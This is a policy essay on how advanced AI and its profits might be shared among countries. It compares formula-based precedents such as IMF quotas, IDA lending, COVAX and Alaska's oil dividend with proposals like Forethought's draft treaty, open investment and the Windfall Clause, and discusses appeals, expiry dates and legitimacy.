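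Many of these exceptions had good reasons. War lowers a country's governance scores, so the formula cuts its money when its people most need help. Yemen's 2024 scores give it a rating of about 1.65. Under a special allocation for countries in severe conflict, IDA can treat such a country as if its rating were 2.5, which would multiply Yemen's money by about 3.5 before any cap applied. But staff must judge which countries qualify for this allocation, and they review the decision every year.

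Actual lending can differ substantially from what the formula implies. On 2024 scores and populations, the formula would give Ethiopia about three-quarters as much as Nigeria, which has many more people. But World Bank figures show that Ethiopia borrowed more from IDA in the 2026 fiscal year, $3.87 billion compared with Nigeria's $2.41 billion. One year's loans are a rough guide, because large projects make lending uneven from year to year and Nigeria can also borrow from the Bank's ordinary lending arm.

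### A formula that nobody has to follow

IDA at least uses its formula. The IMF also has one, for the quotas that govern how much each member contributes, most of its votes and its share of new reserve assets. The Atlantic Council gives the ingredients:

calculated share = (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^k

Each ingredient is the country's percentage of the world total. Openness measures its payments to and from other countries, variability measures how much its foreign income and capital flows fluctuate, and reserves are its holdings of foreign currency and similar assets. The exponent k is 0.95, which slightly favours small countries. If one country is a thousand times as big as another on the combined measure, its share is only about 700 times as big. The IMF then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

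This formula calculates GDP by giving 60% weight to output at market exchange rates and 40% to output adjusted for price differences between countries. The United States produces about 26% of the world's output on the first measure and 15% on the second, so it benefits from a heavier weight on market rates. Economists have reasons to use either measure, but no fact makes 60% the correct weight, and the number looks very much like a compromise.

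The calculation is otherwise mechanical. The IMF publishes the data, most recently for the years up to 2023 in IMF (2025), and anyone with a spreadsheet can work out the shares. But members negotiate their actual quotas, which differ widely from the calculated ones. China's actual share is 6.4%, less than half of what the formula gives it. The American share is 17.4%, while the formula gives about 15%.

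That difference of two or three points matters because a change in quotas needs 85% of the votes. The United States has about 16.5%, so it can block any change alone, and it would come close to losing that veto if its quota fell to the calculated level. The American government also needs approval from Congress before it can accept a larger quota. Members agreed in 2010 to shift some votes to emerging economies, but Congress did not approve the deal until the end of 2015.

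IMF members have not managed another shift since. Emerging and developing economies produce about 60% of the world's output, adjusted for price differences between countries, but have about 40% of the votes. In 2023 members agreed to raise every quota by the same 50%, which leaves voting shares and the American veto unchanged, as the Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform* points out. Even this increase needs written consent from members with 85% of the quotas, according to the IMF. The US Congress had still not approved it in April 2026, when Lawder and Shalal reported for Reuters that the IMF's head, Kristalina Georgieva, was optimistic about getting approval that year. The following month the IMF published another paper on extending the deadline, *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026). Reuters' *BRICS finance chiefs urge reform of global development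 financial institutions* (2026) reports that in September the finance ministers of the BRICS countries, which include China, India and Brazil, again asked for a stronger voice.

The IMF's formula is public and easy to compute, but the members who would lose by it have prevented it from taking effect. Whether a formula keeps allocation a technical matter depends more on whether anyone can reject the result than on how precise the formula is.

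### The $650 billion of 2021

In August 2021, the IMF created $650 billion of special drawing rights (SDRs) to help countries through the pandemic. SDRs are reserve assets that a country can exchange with other members for dollars, euros or other major currencies. Once members had approved the total, the division was mechanical, because each country received SDRs in proportion to its actual quota.

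The United States got about $113 billion and India about $18 billion, or roughly $340 per American and $13 per Indian. Low-income countries together got about $21 billion, around 3% of the total. Development Reimagined complains in *How can the IMF Quota System be Truly Reimagined* (2025) that quotas restrict African countries' access to emergency support as well as their votes, and this allocation was a clear example. Members were addressing a problem of need with a rule from a system designed largely to reflect economic size.

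Rich countries had little use for more reserves and promised to lend about $100 billion worth of their SDRs to poorer ones. Each rich government chose how much to lend, and borrowers had to accept conditions. Some of the money went into the Resilience and Sustainability Trust, whose loans require reform measures and are tied to ordinary IMF programmes. The IMF had allocated the SDRs by formula and without conditions, but much of the help for poor countries came later, at the lenders' discretion.

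Politics also affected the size of the issue. American law lets the Treasury support a new issue without asking Congress if the American portion stays within a limit, and a total of $650 billion kept that portion just under it.

A few countries could not use their share. The Taliban captured Kabul eight days before the SDRs arrived, and the IMF blocked Afghanistan's access because governments had not agreed on whether to recognise the new rulers. Venezuela had a similar problem. Belarus received nearly $1 billion despite Western objections, because most members still dealt with its disputed president. The formula set the amount for each country, but access also depended on whether other governments recognised its government. Good standing would work in much the same way under Forethought's draft treaty.

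### Dividing an AI dividend

Countries in good standing would share 10% of the equity in Intelsat for AGI, half divided equally among countries and half by population. Suppose the project pays out $1 trillion of profit a year, and 190 countries with 8 billion people in total are all in good standing. Each half would then pay $50 billion a year. The equal half would give each country $263 million, and the other half would give it $6.25 per person.

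A state of 10,000 people, about the size of Tuvalu, would receive about $26,300 per person, while India would receive about $6.40. Tuvalu's income from the project would be several times its present GDP, but an Indian family of five could buy only a few bags of rice with its share.

Two other simple rules would divide the same $100 billion very differently. The first uses population alone, which gives every country $12.50 per person. The second counts only people in extreme poverty, which the World Bank now defines as living on less than $3 a day. About 800 million people do, so each country would get $125 for each one. The figures for India and the Democratic Republic of the Congo assume about 75 million and 90 million people below that line.

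| Rule | State of 10,000 people | India | DR Congo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half equal, half by population | $263 million | $9.3 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Population alone | $125,000 | $18 billion | $1.4 billion |
| People in extreme poverty | $1.25 million at most | $9.4 billion | $11 billion |

All three rules are mechanical, and each has a respectable argument for it. Equal shares treat states as equals, as the UN General Assembly does, while shares based on population treat people as equals. The poverty rule sends money where it would probably do the most good. Compared with allocation by population alone, the equal half of the draft's rule benefits countries with fewer than 42 million people. About four-fifths of countries are that small, so most governments would vote for the draft's rule even though most people live in countries that would receive less under it.

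The inputs would also become political once money depended on them. Nigeria divides federal revenue among its states partly by population, and Nigerians have fought over their censuses for decades. The last one was in 2006. Poverty is even harder to measure. In June 2025 the World Bank used new price data to raise its poverty line from $2.15 to $3 a day, and its count of extremely poor people in India rose from about 34 million to about 75 million. Under the poverty rule, that revision would have been worth more than $3 billion a year to India. Governments run the surveys behind these figures, and India withheld the one it carried out in 2017–18.

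The decision to share 10% matters more than any of these choices. The American stake of 52% would bring in $520 billion, or about $1,500 per American, though the United States would also have provided 52% of the investment. Moving one more percentage point of equity into the shared pool would add $10 billion, which is more than India's entire share.

The project could also shrink the dividend, possibly to nothing for years, without changing the formula or any country's share of the equity. Forethought wants the project to pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, and that money would come out of profit. The draft's list of major decisions does not include how much to reinvest, so the United States could decide this alone.

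### When members can buy outside the rule

COVAX was the most ambitious recent attempt to share a scarce technology by formula. The World Health Organization and two international vaccine bodies, Gavi and CEPI, set it up in 2020 to buy COVID-19 vaccines for the whole world. Rich countries could join and pay for their own doses, while donors would pay for poor countries' doses. Each country would receive doses in proportion to its population until it had enough for 20% of its people. After that, COVAX would prioritize countries by need.

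The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues argued at the time that equal percentages were unfair because they ignored how badly each country was suffering, so a country with few cases would get the same priority as one with full hospitals. The planners also had good reasons for their choice, since twenty per cent roughly covered health workers, old people and others at high risk, and an equal rule was probably easier for governments to accept quickly.

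The rule made less difference than either side hoped, because it applied only to doses COVAX had. Rich governments had already ordered most of the early supply directly from manufacturers. Canada ordered several doses for every resident and still took some from COVAX in early 2021, as the rules allowed. COVAX relied heavily on a manufacturer in India, and that spring the Indian government stopped exports to deal with an outbreak at home. COVAX had aimed to deliver 2 billion doses in 2021 and delivered fewer than 1 billion. At the end of the year, about a tenth of Africans were fully vaccinated, compared with well over half of people in rich countries.

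In October 2021 COVAX began to give priority to countries with low vaccination coverage, counting doses from all sources. This was a sensible correction, but rich countries had already been vaccinating people for ten months.

An AI allocator could have the same difficulty. Its members would be tempted to keep their best models at home, or to buy from a friendly developer first and still take their formula share. The ban on outside training in Forethought's draft would make its formula much more effective than COVAX's. It would also make the allocator more powerful, because a country it treated badly would have no competing supplier to turn to.

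### When the owners need the money

Alaska's oil dividend failed for internal reasons. The state has saved part of its oil revenue in a permanent fund since the 1970s, and the fund is now worth more than $80 billion. Under a state law, roughly half of the fund's average yearly earnings over five years should go to residents in equal cheques. The shares are equal partly because the US Supreme Court struck down Alaska's first plan in 1982, which would have paid people more the longer they had lived there.

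The state followed the formula for more than three decades. Then oil prices collapsed, causing a budget shortfall, and in 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend. Residents received $1,022 instead of about $2,050. Past and present legislators sued, and in 2017 the state's supreme court ruled that the dividend needed an appropriation every year, like any other spending, regardless of the formula.

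The formula is still law, but legislators now set the dividend each year after debating it alongside schools and taxes. Alaskans have not received the full statutory amount since 2015. In 2022, when oil prices were high and an election was near, they got $3,284. In 2025 they got $1,000, when they would have received about $3,800 under the formula.

Alaska's legislators may have been right to prefer schools, but people who relied on the money could not count on it, because the legislature could release itself from the rule when the rule became expensive. Those people could at least vote. Under Forethought's draft, a two-thirds majority can amend the treaty, and the nine founding members hold 67% of the equity. They could abolish the dividend for everybody else without the vote of any country that depended on it.

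### What a formula still achieves

These failures are easy to see partly because there was a formula. Any Alaskan can check that the 2025 dividend was about $2,800 less than the formula required, whereas a country that gets a slightly harsher IMF programme than its neighbour can't calculate what a fair one would have been. The World Bank's *Resource Management* reports that the Bank has published the numerical scores IDA uses since 2005. A finance minister can therefore find the criterion that cost the country money and dispute it.

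Predictability is valuable too. A government that knows roughly what it will receive for three years can hire teachers with the money, which would be foolish if the amount depended on winning favour each year. It also has less reason to trade a UN vote for better treatment.

Breaking a rule is politically damaging even when it is legal. Walker became deeply unpopular over the dividend and gave up his campaign for re-election in 2018. Mike Dunleavy won that election after promising to pay the full amount, but could not get the legislature to agree. The formula did not bind either governor, but both had to explain why the full dividend was not paid.

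Rules can restrain even the most powerful member. Some American politicians objected to the 2021 SDR issue because Russia, China and Iran would get their shares. The US government could have blocked the whole issue but could not exclude those three countries from it, and it accepted the issue as it stood. If the IMF had distributed the $650 billion case by case, Iran would probably have received nothing.

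The best argument for formulas is that people can argue openly about an exponent once and then leave it alone for some years. This argument doesn't require formulas to be value-free. Agreement may also be easier before people know who will gain, although members of the Seabed Authority have failed to settle their exponent even with no money to divide. A formula for allocating cash can therefore be nearly mechanical and fairly well insulated from politics, provided that recipients have a say in changing it and can't easily be made ineligible.

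### Why access is harder to share by formula

Unlike money, access to AI does not come in identical units. It is not worth the same in Kinshasa as in Toronto, the recipient cannot save it, and shares of it don't always add up to the total.

The Diffusion Rule's equal caps were a simple formula for access. They worked out at one chip for every 11 people in Malta and one for every 29,000 in India. A cap based on population would look fairer, but for every 50,000 chips India received, Malta would get about 19, which is hardly enough for a serious data centre. A chip's value also depends on the country's electricity supply, engineers and existing chips.

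If the allocator shared out computing time instead, a large part of an equal share per person would go unused where few people have a reliable internet connection, while firms elsewhere waited. IDA has a similar problem when a government cannot spend its allocation, and it usually moves the money to other countries in the last year of the three-year round. But unused computing time cannot be saved for later, so the allocator would have to reassign capacity continuously, and somebody would have to set the priorities for doing so.

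An allocator can also get round a formula by lowering the quality of what it supplies. COVAX counted doses, but many of those that rich countries donated late in 2021 were close to their expiry date. In December alone, poor countries turned down more than 100 million, mainly for that reason. An AI allocator could give Kenya its full share of hours, but on last year's model. If the rule specified the best model, the allocator might supply it with slower responses, or with safeguards that blocked half of Kenyan biologists' requests. Negotiators could add a clause against each of these tactics, but they would have to keep adding clauses as the technology changed.

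The most serious obstacle is danger. A misused model can harm people far outside the country that received it, and neither that country's population nor its poverty rate indicates the risk. The allocator would need to know who was asking for access, what they wanted it for, and how well they guarded the system. It could turn the answers into scores, as IDA does with corruption, and put them into a formula. But IDA's staff have rated the same kinds of things for decades and can see how countries with low scores fared. A new model may have abilities that nobody has tested for, so the people assigning scores would be relying on judgement for the most important part of the formula.

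An allocator would also need the freedom to act before the next scoring round. Dividends don't have to be cancelled within the hour, but an allocator that learned of a way past its model's safeguards could not wait for two-thirds of its members to meet. It would cut off some users at once and decide afterwards which to let back in, as the US Commerce Department did in June 2026 with a list of more than 100 names.

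## Which designs would leave an AI allocator with less power over national economies?

Any allocator of advanced AI will need some discretion, because a decision like whether to shut off a dangerous user may have to be made within the hour and can't be reduced to a formula. Its designers can still limit that discretion. They could take some decisions away from the allocator, for example by leaving them to a market or a contract, or they could let it decide but restrict the reasons it can act on. Each of these designs gives more power to someone else, and a poor country may not prefer dealing with them instead.

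### Selling shares instead of allocating benefits

One design has no international allocator. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) would leave AGI to one or more companies whose shares people and governments everywhere could buy. Shareholders would receive the proceeds in proportion to their holdings, and customers would buy access at whatever price the company charged.

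In Bostrom's main example, a single American company has three classes of shares. Every share carries the same claim on profits, but a class A share has one vote, a class B share has ten and a class C share has a thousand. Anyone could buy class A. The other two might be open only to citizens of countries that accepted a framework for responsible AI, with class C going to founders and other key parties. Investors from any one country might be limited to 20% of the company. The figures are only illustrations, but control would be very unequal under them. If class C made up 1% of the shares and class A the rest, class C holders would have 91% of the votes.

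Foreigners would hesitate to invest if the American government could later seize the company. Bostrom therefore wants the government to promise, ideally in laws and treaties, not to nationalise it, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. The company could also keep data centres and model weights abroad. Its American data centres might run only while enough foreign governments kept sending coded signals, so that no single government could stop them by withholding its signal, but two-thirds acting together could.

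Bostrom compares fairness using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and 1 if one person owns everything. The coefficient for share ownership worldwide is plausibly 0.90 to 0.92. It would be 0.96 for an AGI project owned by the American government, even if every American had an equal stake, because the other 95.8% of humanity would have nothing.

Open investment does better, but the alternative it is compared with is weak. The same method gives about 0.6 for Forethought's draft treaty, if each country's equity belongs equally to its people and the 23% for later buyers is spread evenly over the rest of the world. If a few rich investors bought that 23%, the figure would be about 0.85. Bostrom would answer that such treaties take years to negotiate and may never happen, while AI companies already sell shares.

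Buying shares also costs money. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office values half the stock of the biggest American AI companies at about $7 trillion (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, 2026), so all of it would be worth about $14 trillion. Kenya has about 0.7% of the world's people, and a matching share of the stock would cost it nearly $100 billion, or roughly three-quarters of its annual output. Kenya would also gain only if the companies did better than other investors expected, since the share price already reflects the profits they expect. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) describes the coming share offerings of OpenAI and Anthropic as worth several trillion dollars, so investors already expect large profits.

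Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but asks what realistic alternative would give them more. Charities and governments could buy shares on their behalf, and revenue from taxes on the profits would reach some people who own no shares.

Under this design, an allocator would not control the proceeds, but the company would still control access by choosing its customers, prices and permitted uses. Competition among several companies would limit that power, whereas a single company would itself be an allocator, owned by shareholders. Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one company or several.

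The host government could still restrict sales abroad on security grounds, as Bostrom acknowledges. When the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners in June 2026, a foreign shareholder would have kept the investment but lost access to the model. The host government could also reintroduce conditions by limiting who can buy shares. Bostrom suggests that the United States might offer the right to buy class C shares to countries that joined its export restrictions.

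AI companies and their investors would probably like open investment, since it resembles what they do now. Rival powers would like it less and might keep their own AI projects. Other governments would notice that most of the tax on the profits went to the United States. But the largest obstacle may be American voters. *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a survey in which 69% supported making AI companies hand half their stock to a public fund. Foreign investors would need a promise that this would never happen.

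### Promising the money before it exists

Companies might agree more easily to share profits they do not yet have and may never earn. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) designed a contract based on this idea in *The Windfall Clause*. A company that signed it would give away a larger share of its pre-tax profits as those profits grew relative to world output.

Their worked example is a company that earns $5 trillion from AI in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars:

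| Profit as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in this bracket | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | None | $0 |

The company would owe $488.12 billion, a little under 10% of its profit. Because each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket, earning more would never leave the company poorer. The small payments in the second bracket are meant to make the company and the recipients set up their procedures early, when O'Keefe and colleagues expect people to argue more about what is right and less about what they stand to gain.

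The thresholds are very high. World output is now about $120 trillion, so the 20% rate would begin at a yearly profit of $1.2 trillion, several times what any company has ever earned. A company with a profit of $200 billion would owe only $0.8 billion. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* objects that the clause does nothing until AI has concentrated wealth to an extreme degree. Yelizarova's *The Missing Institution* calls the original version "likely insufficient", partly because companies can shift, hide or reinvest their profits. Forethought's proposed project could reduce its dividend in the same ways.

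If somebody can enforce it, a clause of this kind removes the power to decide how much to share, but not the power to decide who receives the money. O'Keefe and colleagues leave that decision open. In their example, whoever made it would distribute more than twice what rich countries gave in foreign aid in 2024. They also suggest encouraging companies to sign by letting them influence the spending, which would return some of the power to those companies.

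A payment to every person on earth would leave an AI allocator much less to decide. The Future of Life Institute describes this as the original idea behind the Windfall Trust, which hoped to create a fund that gave everyone a share from birth. Yelizarova, one of its founding researchers, wants the claim to be a legal right. Alaska's legislature can cut the state's dividend, but the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians protects its members' casino dividends under tribal law. Perhaps people should also be unable to sell their claims. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for state companies in the 1990s, and Yelizarova recalls that many sold them cheaply to brokers.

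Some governments would object to foreign money that reached their citizens without passing through the treasury, and they could obstruct it because they issue identity documents and license banks. Yelizarova would pay the poorest communities first until there was enough money for everyone. That is sensible, but somebody would have to decide which communities were poorest.

No such fund is close to existing. The Windfall Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* describes more modest work, helping governments choose policies for an economic disruption. Politicians have taken up the idea of a public fund, but for their own citizens. Sanders's bill, introduced in June 2026, would take half the stock of the largest American AI companies through a one-time tax. Paying out 5% of the fund each year would give every American a little over $1,000, or about $43 to each person if the money were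 shared worldwide. In Britain, Byrne's *A Piece of the Machine* (2026) calls for a National AI Dividend Fund. Anthropic's policy plan mentions AI wealth funds as a response to unemployment above historic highs, according to The Decoder.

A national fund could make things worse for people in other countries. Under the Sanders bill, seven commissioners would vote the public's shares to block decisions that harmed Americans, but they would have no duty to a hospital in Nairobi that depended on the same companies. If the dividend became popular, American politicians would also have a reason to keep prices high for foreign customers. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, worries that OpenAI and Anthropic may want the government as a shareholder to protect themselves from regulation.

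### Limiting the reasons for refusal

If governments create an allocator anyway, its charter could list the only grounds on which it may refuse a country, such as stealing model weights, training a forbidden model or helping to make weapons of mass destruction. The allocator could then no longer refuse a country over electricity prices or clean energy.

A closed list needs an exception for dangers nobody foresaw, but a powerful member can use that exception to justify almost anything. World trade rules let a country break its commitments to protect its "essential security interests". The United States used this exception to defend its 2018 steel tariffs, although most of the steel it imported came from friendly countries. When World Trade Organization (WTO) panels rejected that defence in December 2022, the American government replied that only it could judge its own security. An allocator's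 charter could make the exception temporary. For example, the allocator might act on an unlisted danger for 60 days, after which access would resume unless two-thirds of the members had added that danger to the list.

A rule of equal terms would protect countries from less obvious forms of discrimination. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, which favours using access as a bargaining tool, suggests that the United States could offer other countries models one to three generations old, slow the models down, filter their answers or monitor their use. The rule would have to cover all of these practices. It would probably work best if it applied to users, so that a hospital in Lagos that passed the same security test as one in Leeds got the same model at the same price. Members that had paid for the project would object to charging outsiders the same price as themselves, and poor countries would object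 that a uniform security test is much harder for them to pass.

Notice before withdrawal is valuable if a country has another system it can switch to. In the earlier worked example, a year's notice would let the country move its hospitals and tax office to the open-weight model, reducing its loss of output from 38% to 7%. A country without chips could not run that model, so notice would not help it. The allocator would need to act at once against some dangers, but it could usually block the dangerous user or capability and leave the rest of the country's service running.

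### Who would hear an appeal

The World Bank has tried to let outsiders challenge its decisions. Its board created the Inspection Panel in 1993, after an independent review found that the Bank had broken its own rules while supporting a dam in India's Narmada valley. Two or more people who believe a Bank project has harmed them can complain to the panel. Its three members investigate whether the Bank followed its own policies, and they can never work for the Bank afterwards.

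The panel has had some effect. Its first case concerned the Arun III dam in Nepal, a project the Bank dropped in 1995. In 2000 the panel criticised a plan to move tens of thousands of poor farmers to a traditionally Tibetan area of China. The Chinese government then withdrew its loan request and said it would pay for the project itself, so the complainants' success against the Bank did not stop the project.

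The panel cannot halt a project or award compensation. It reports to the Bank's board, which decides what to do. Borrowing governments on the board resisted many of the panel's early investigations, and in 1999 the board had to agree to stop debating the merits of a complaint before allowing an investigation. Even so, the panel has fully investigated only a minority of the complaints it has received.

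The panel would also be unsuited to most disputes over AI, because it hears complaints from people harmed by a project, not from governments that the Bank has turned down. Uganda's government could not have used it to challenge the 2023 lending freeze. The panel may even add to the conditions on borrowers, since staff who expect complaints have a reason to demand more safeguards.

The United Nations has a closer precedent in its sanctions on people linked to al-Qaida, which also rest partly on secret evidence. An independent ombudsperson reviews requests to leave the sanctions list and can see some of that evidence in private. Since 2011, any name the ombudsperson recommends removing comes off after 60 days unless all fifteen governments on the committee agree to keep it or the Security Council votes to keep it. Most completed cases have ended in removal. An AI allocator could copy this rule,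 so that a country regained access unless all the members agreed to deny it. A single friendly government would then be enough to protect a country, which the US government might find hard to accept for Iran.

A powerful member can also disable an appeal body by blocking appointments to it. The United States blocked new judges for the WTO's highest court until, in December 2019, the court had too few to hear new appeals. An allocator's charter could let judges stay in office until they are replaced.

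### Letting the first deal expire

If members can't agree on fair terms now, they could agree on temporary ones. Forethought's draft treaty would expire within five years of AGI's arrival. Forethought reasons that designing a government for a world with AGI is very hard, and that people will do it better after more thought and with AI's help.

Forethought would fix each member's votes until the expiry date. If votes followed population, a country could try to seize power by growing fast, perhaps by creating digital citizens. Forethought acknowledges that fixed votes could become very disproportionate over time, so the expiry date has to limit that problem, as regular updates would in other systems.

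Most of the money may arrive after that date. If profits grew by 30% a year for twenty years, the first five years would bring in only 1.4% of the total. A generous American share under the interim treaty would therefore cost other countries little if the share ended with the treaty, but for the same reason the United States would fight hard to keep it.

The draft gives a deadline but no rule for what happens if members miss it. If the old terms continued, the United States could keep its 52% of the votes by refusing every alternative. If all the terms lapsed, the ban on training frontier models outside the project would end too, which could start a dangerous race. A better default would be something the strongest member liked less than a compromise, such as an automatic 40% cap on any member's votes, the limit Intelsat once used.

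Governments have let such deadlines pass before. The UN Charter of 1945 put a conference to review the Charter on the agenda for the General Assembly's tenth session. In 1955 the Assembly agreed to hold one at a suitable time, but it never has. The five permanent members of the Security Council still have their vetoes, and no amendment can pass without their consent.

Expiry dates may do more good on individual conditions. If each condition lapsed after three years unless the allocator could show that it was still necessary, officials would no longer have to take the blame for dropping a safety rule. Safety experts might reasonably object that they cannot prove a rule is still necessary if it has prevented every accident.

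### The case for conditions and discretion

People who think advanced AI could kill millions may find all these limits reckless. Even Bostrom, who wants to limit governments' power over AI companies, compares managing a fast-moving AI project to running a military campaign, which depends on commanders' judgement and can't be done by issuing regulations. A closed list and a 60-day deadline work poorly if AI capabilities change every month.

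Conditional benefits can also persuade countries to cooperate when nobody could force them to. *Sharing the AI Windfall* gives the example of the United States offering its allies monitored access to its best models if they act at home to stop AI weapons from spreading. It cites as a precedent the Marshall Plan, which helped western Europe recover after 1945 and strengthened American alliances. A country that got the same benefits whatever it did would have less reason to restrain its own developers.

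Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a more ambitious bargain in 2024. A coalition of democracies would seek military superiority through AI, which Amodei called the stick, and offer to share AI's benefits, the carrot, with countries that supported its strategy to promote democracy. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes another aim, "isolating our worst adversaries". In *The Hopium Wars*, the physicist Max Tegmark called this strategy "fundamentally flawed" and argued that only the machines will win if the United States and China race to build AGI.

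In June 2026 Amodei described the coalition again, this time offering its members more reassurance. Each nation would keep "full authority over its own affairs", and countries that were not natural allies could join if they met its standards. He still thought membership should become steadily more attractive and staying outside less so.

The standards would cover many of a country's affairs. Members would deny chips to adversaries, reject AI-powered repression, and have safeguards like those Amodei recommends for the United States, including a ban on using fully autonomous weapons at home. They would also harmonise the approval of medicines and coordinate their economic policies if AI destroyed jobs. Many of these are good ideas, and Amodei presents them as cooperation between sovereign states. But a country that joined because staying out would be too damaging would be accepting standards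 on more subjects than the IMF's core areas cover.

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. If that is right, the case for rewarding restraint is stronger, because a slowdown would fail if others used it to catch up.

However, broad discretion makes such a reward less convincing. Suppose the country in the worked example could build its own AI and gain 5.1 a year, or give up its programme for free access to the allocator's AI, worth 6.2. If it could never restart the programme, it should accept only if it was more than about 80% sure of keeping that access. An allocator that could withdraw access for any reason would struggle to persuade it. *Sharing the AI Windfall* recommends addressing this problem with treaties, outside verification and steps that both sides can reverse. It also warns that no promise may be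 believable once the leading country is strong enough to break it without much harm to itself.

Anyone who wants conditions in order to secure cooperation therefore also has a reason to support notice and appeal. Notice and appeal conflict more seriously with safety, but mostly in emergencies. An allocator could be free to stop a dangerous use for a few weeks but have very little freedom to punish a country for years. China might reject even that arrangement, because a few weeks without AI could decide a war.

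### When an allocator would have a right to rule

An allocator could respect all these limits and still have no right to give orders. Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, proposed a standard for bodies such as the WTO. They thought that global democracy was out of reach and that the consent of governments was not enough, since weak states often cannot refuse and many governments do not represent their people. They asked for several things together:

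- the continuing consent of democratic states
- no persistent violation of basic human rights
- benefits that no feasible alternative would provide better
- conduct that matches the institution's own stated goals and procedures
- enough openness for outsiders to check its record and challenge its goals

Forethought's draft would do well on consent, because all nine founders are democracies and chose to join. It might meet the benefits test if a monopoly made AI safer, but not if competing companies with open-weight models could serve poor countries better at no greater risk. It does worst on openness. A country that lost its good standing would have no right to see the evidence, and a journalist could not find out whether the members had treated that country like any other. Publishing the reasons and allowing an independent appeal would fix much of this, even if the evidence stayed secret.

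Buchanan and Keohane kept this standard modest because they wanted to identify institutions that deserve support in an unjust world. An allocator could meet it even if it divided the proceeds very unequally.

Thomas Nagel (2005), in *The Problem of Global Justice*, would go further and deny that outsiders have any claim to a fair division. A state forces its citizens to obey laws that it makes in their name, so it owes them a justification for the inequalities those laws produce. Nagel held that people in different countries have no such relation, and owe each other respect for basic rights and help in extreme need, but not economic equality. International bodies such as the WTO do not change this, because they do not claim to rule individuals and governments bargain over their rules.

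On this view, an allocator would have roughly the same duties to Kenya as a foreign company does. It should not help starve Kenyans, but it could sell them AI on any terms their government accepted.

One reply draws on Nagel's own view that a colonial government owed its subjects justice, although they had never voted for it, because it expected them to accept its laws as binding and not merely to fear its soldiers. Forethought's allocator would expect something similar from countries outside it, which would have to obey a limit on training that they had no vote on. Nagel could answer that these countries, unlike colonial subjects, may refuse the bargain. That answer is stronger for a country with good open-weight models and the chips to run them than for a country with neither, which would have little real choice.

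In *Extra Rempublicam Nulla Justitia?* (2006), Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel defended a standard between charity and full equality. They argued that a global body must give some weight to the interests of everyone affected and let them be heard if its rules have large consequences and countries cannot realistically leave. Under this standard, a country outside the AI project could demand reasons and a hearing, but would not be entitled to an equal share of the profits. This seems about right for an allocator that controls access to AI but not armies or courts.

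Nagel thought powerful states would first build unjust global institutions that suited them, and that people would then demand better, so that "the path from anarchy to justice must go through injustice". Forethought accepts a similar start and admits that its founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". But people could press such demands on past institutions because powerful states needed their labour, markets or cooperation. If advanced AI made those things much less valuable, countries outside the project might get only the rights that its first treaty gave them.
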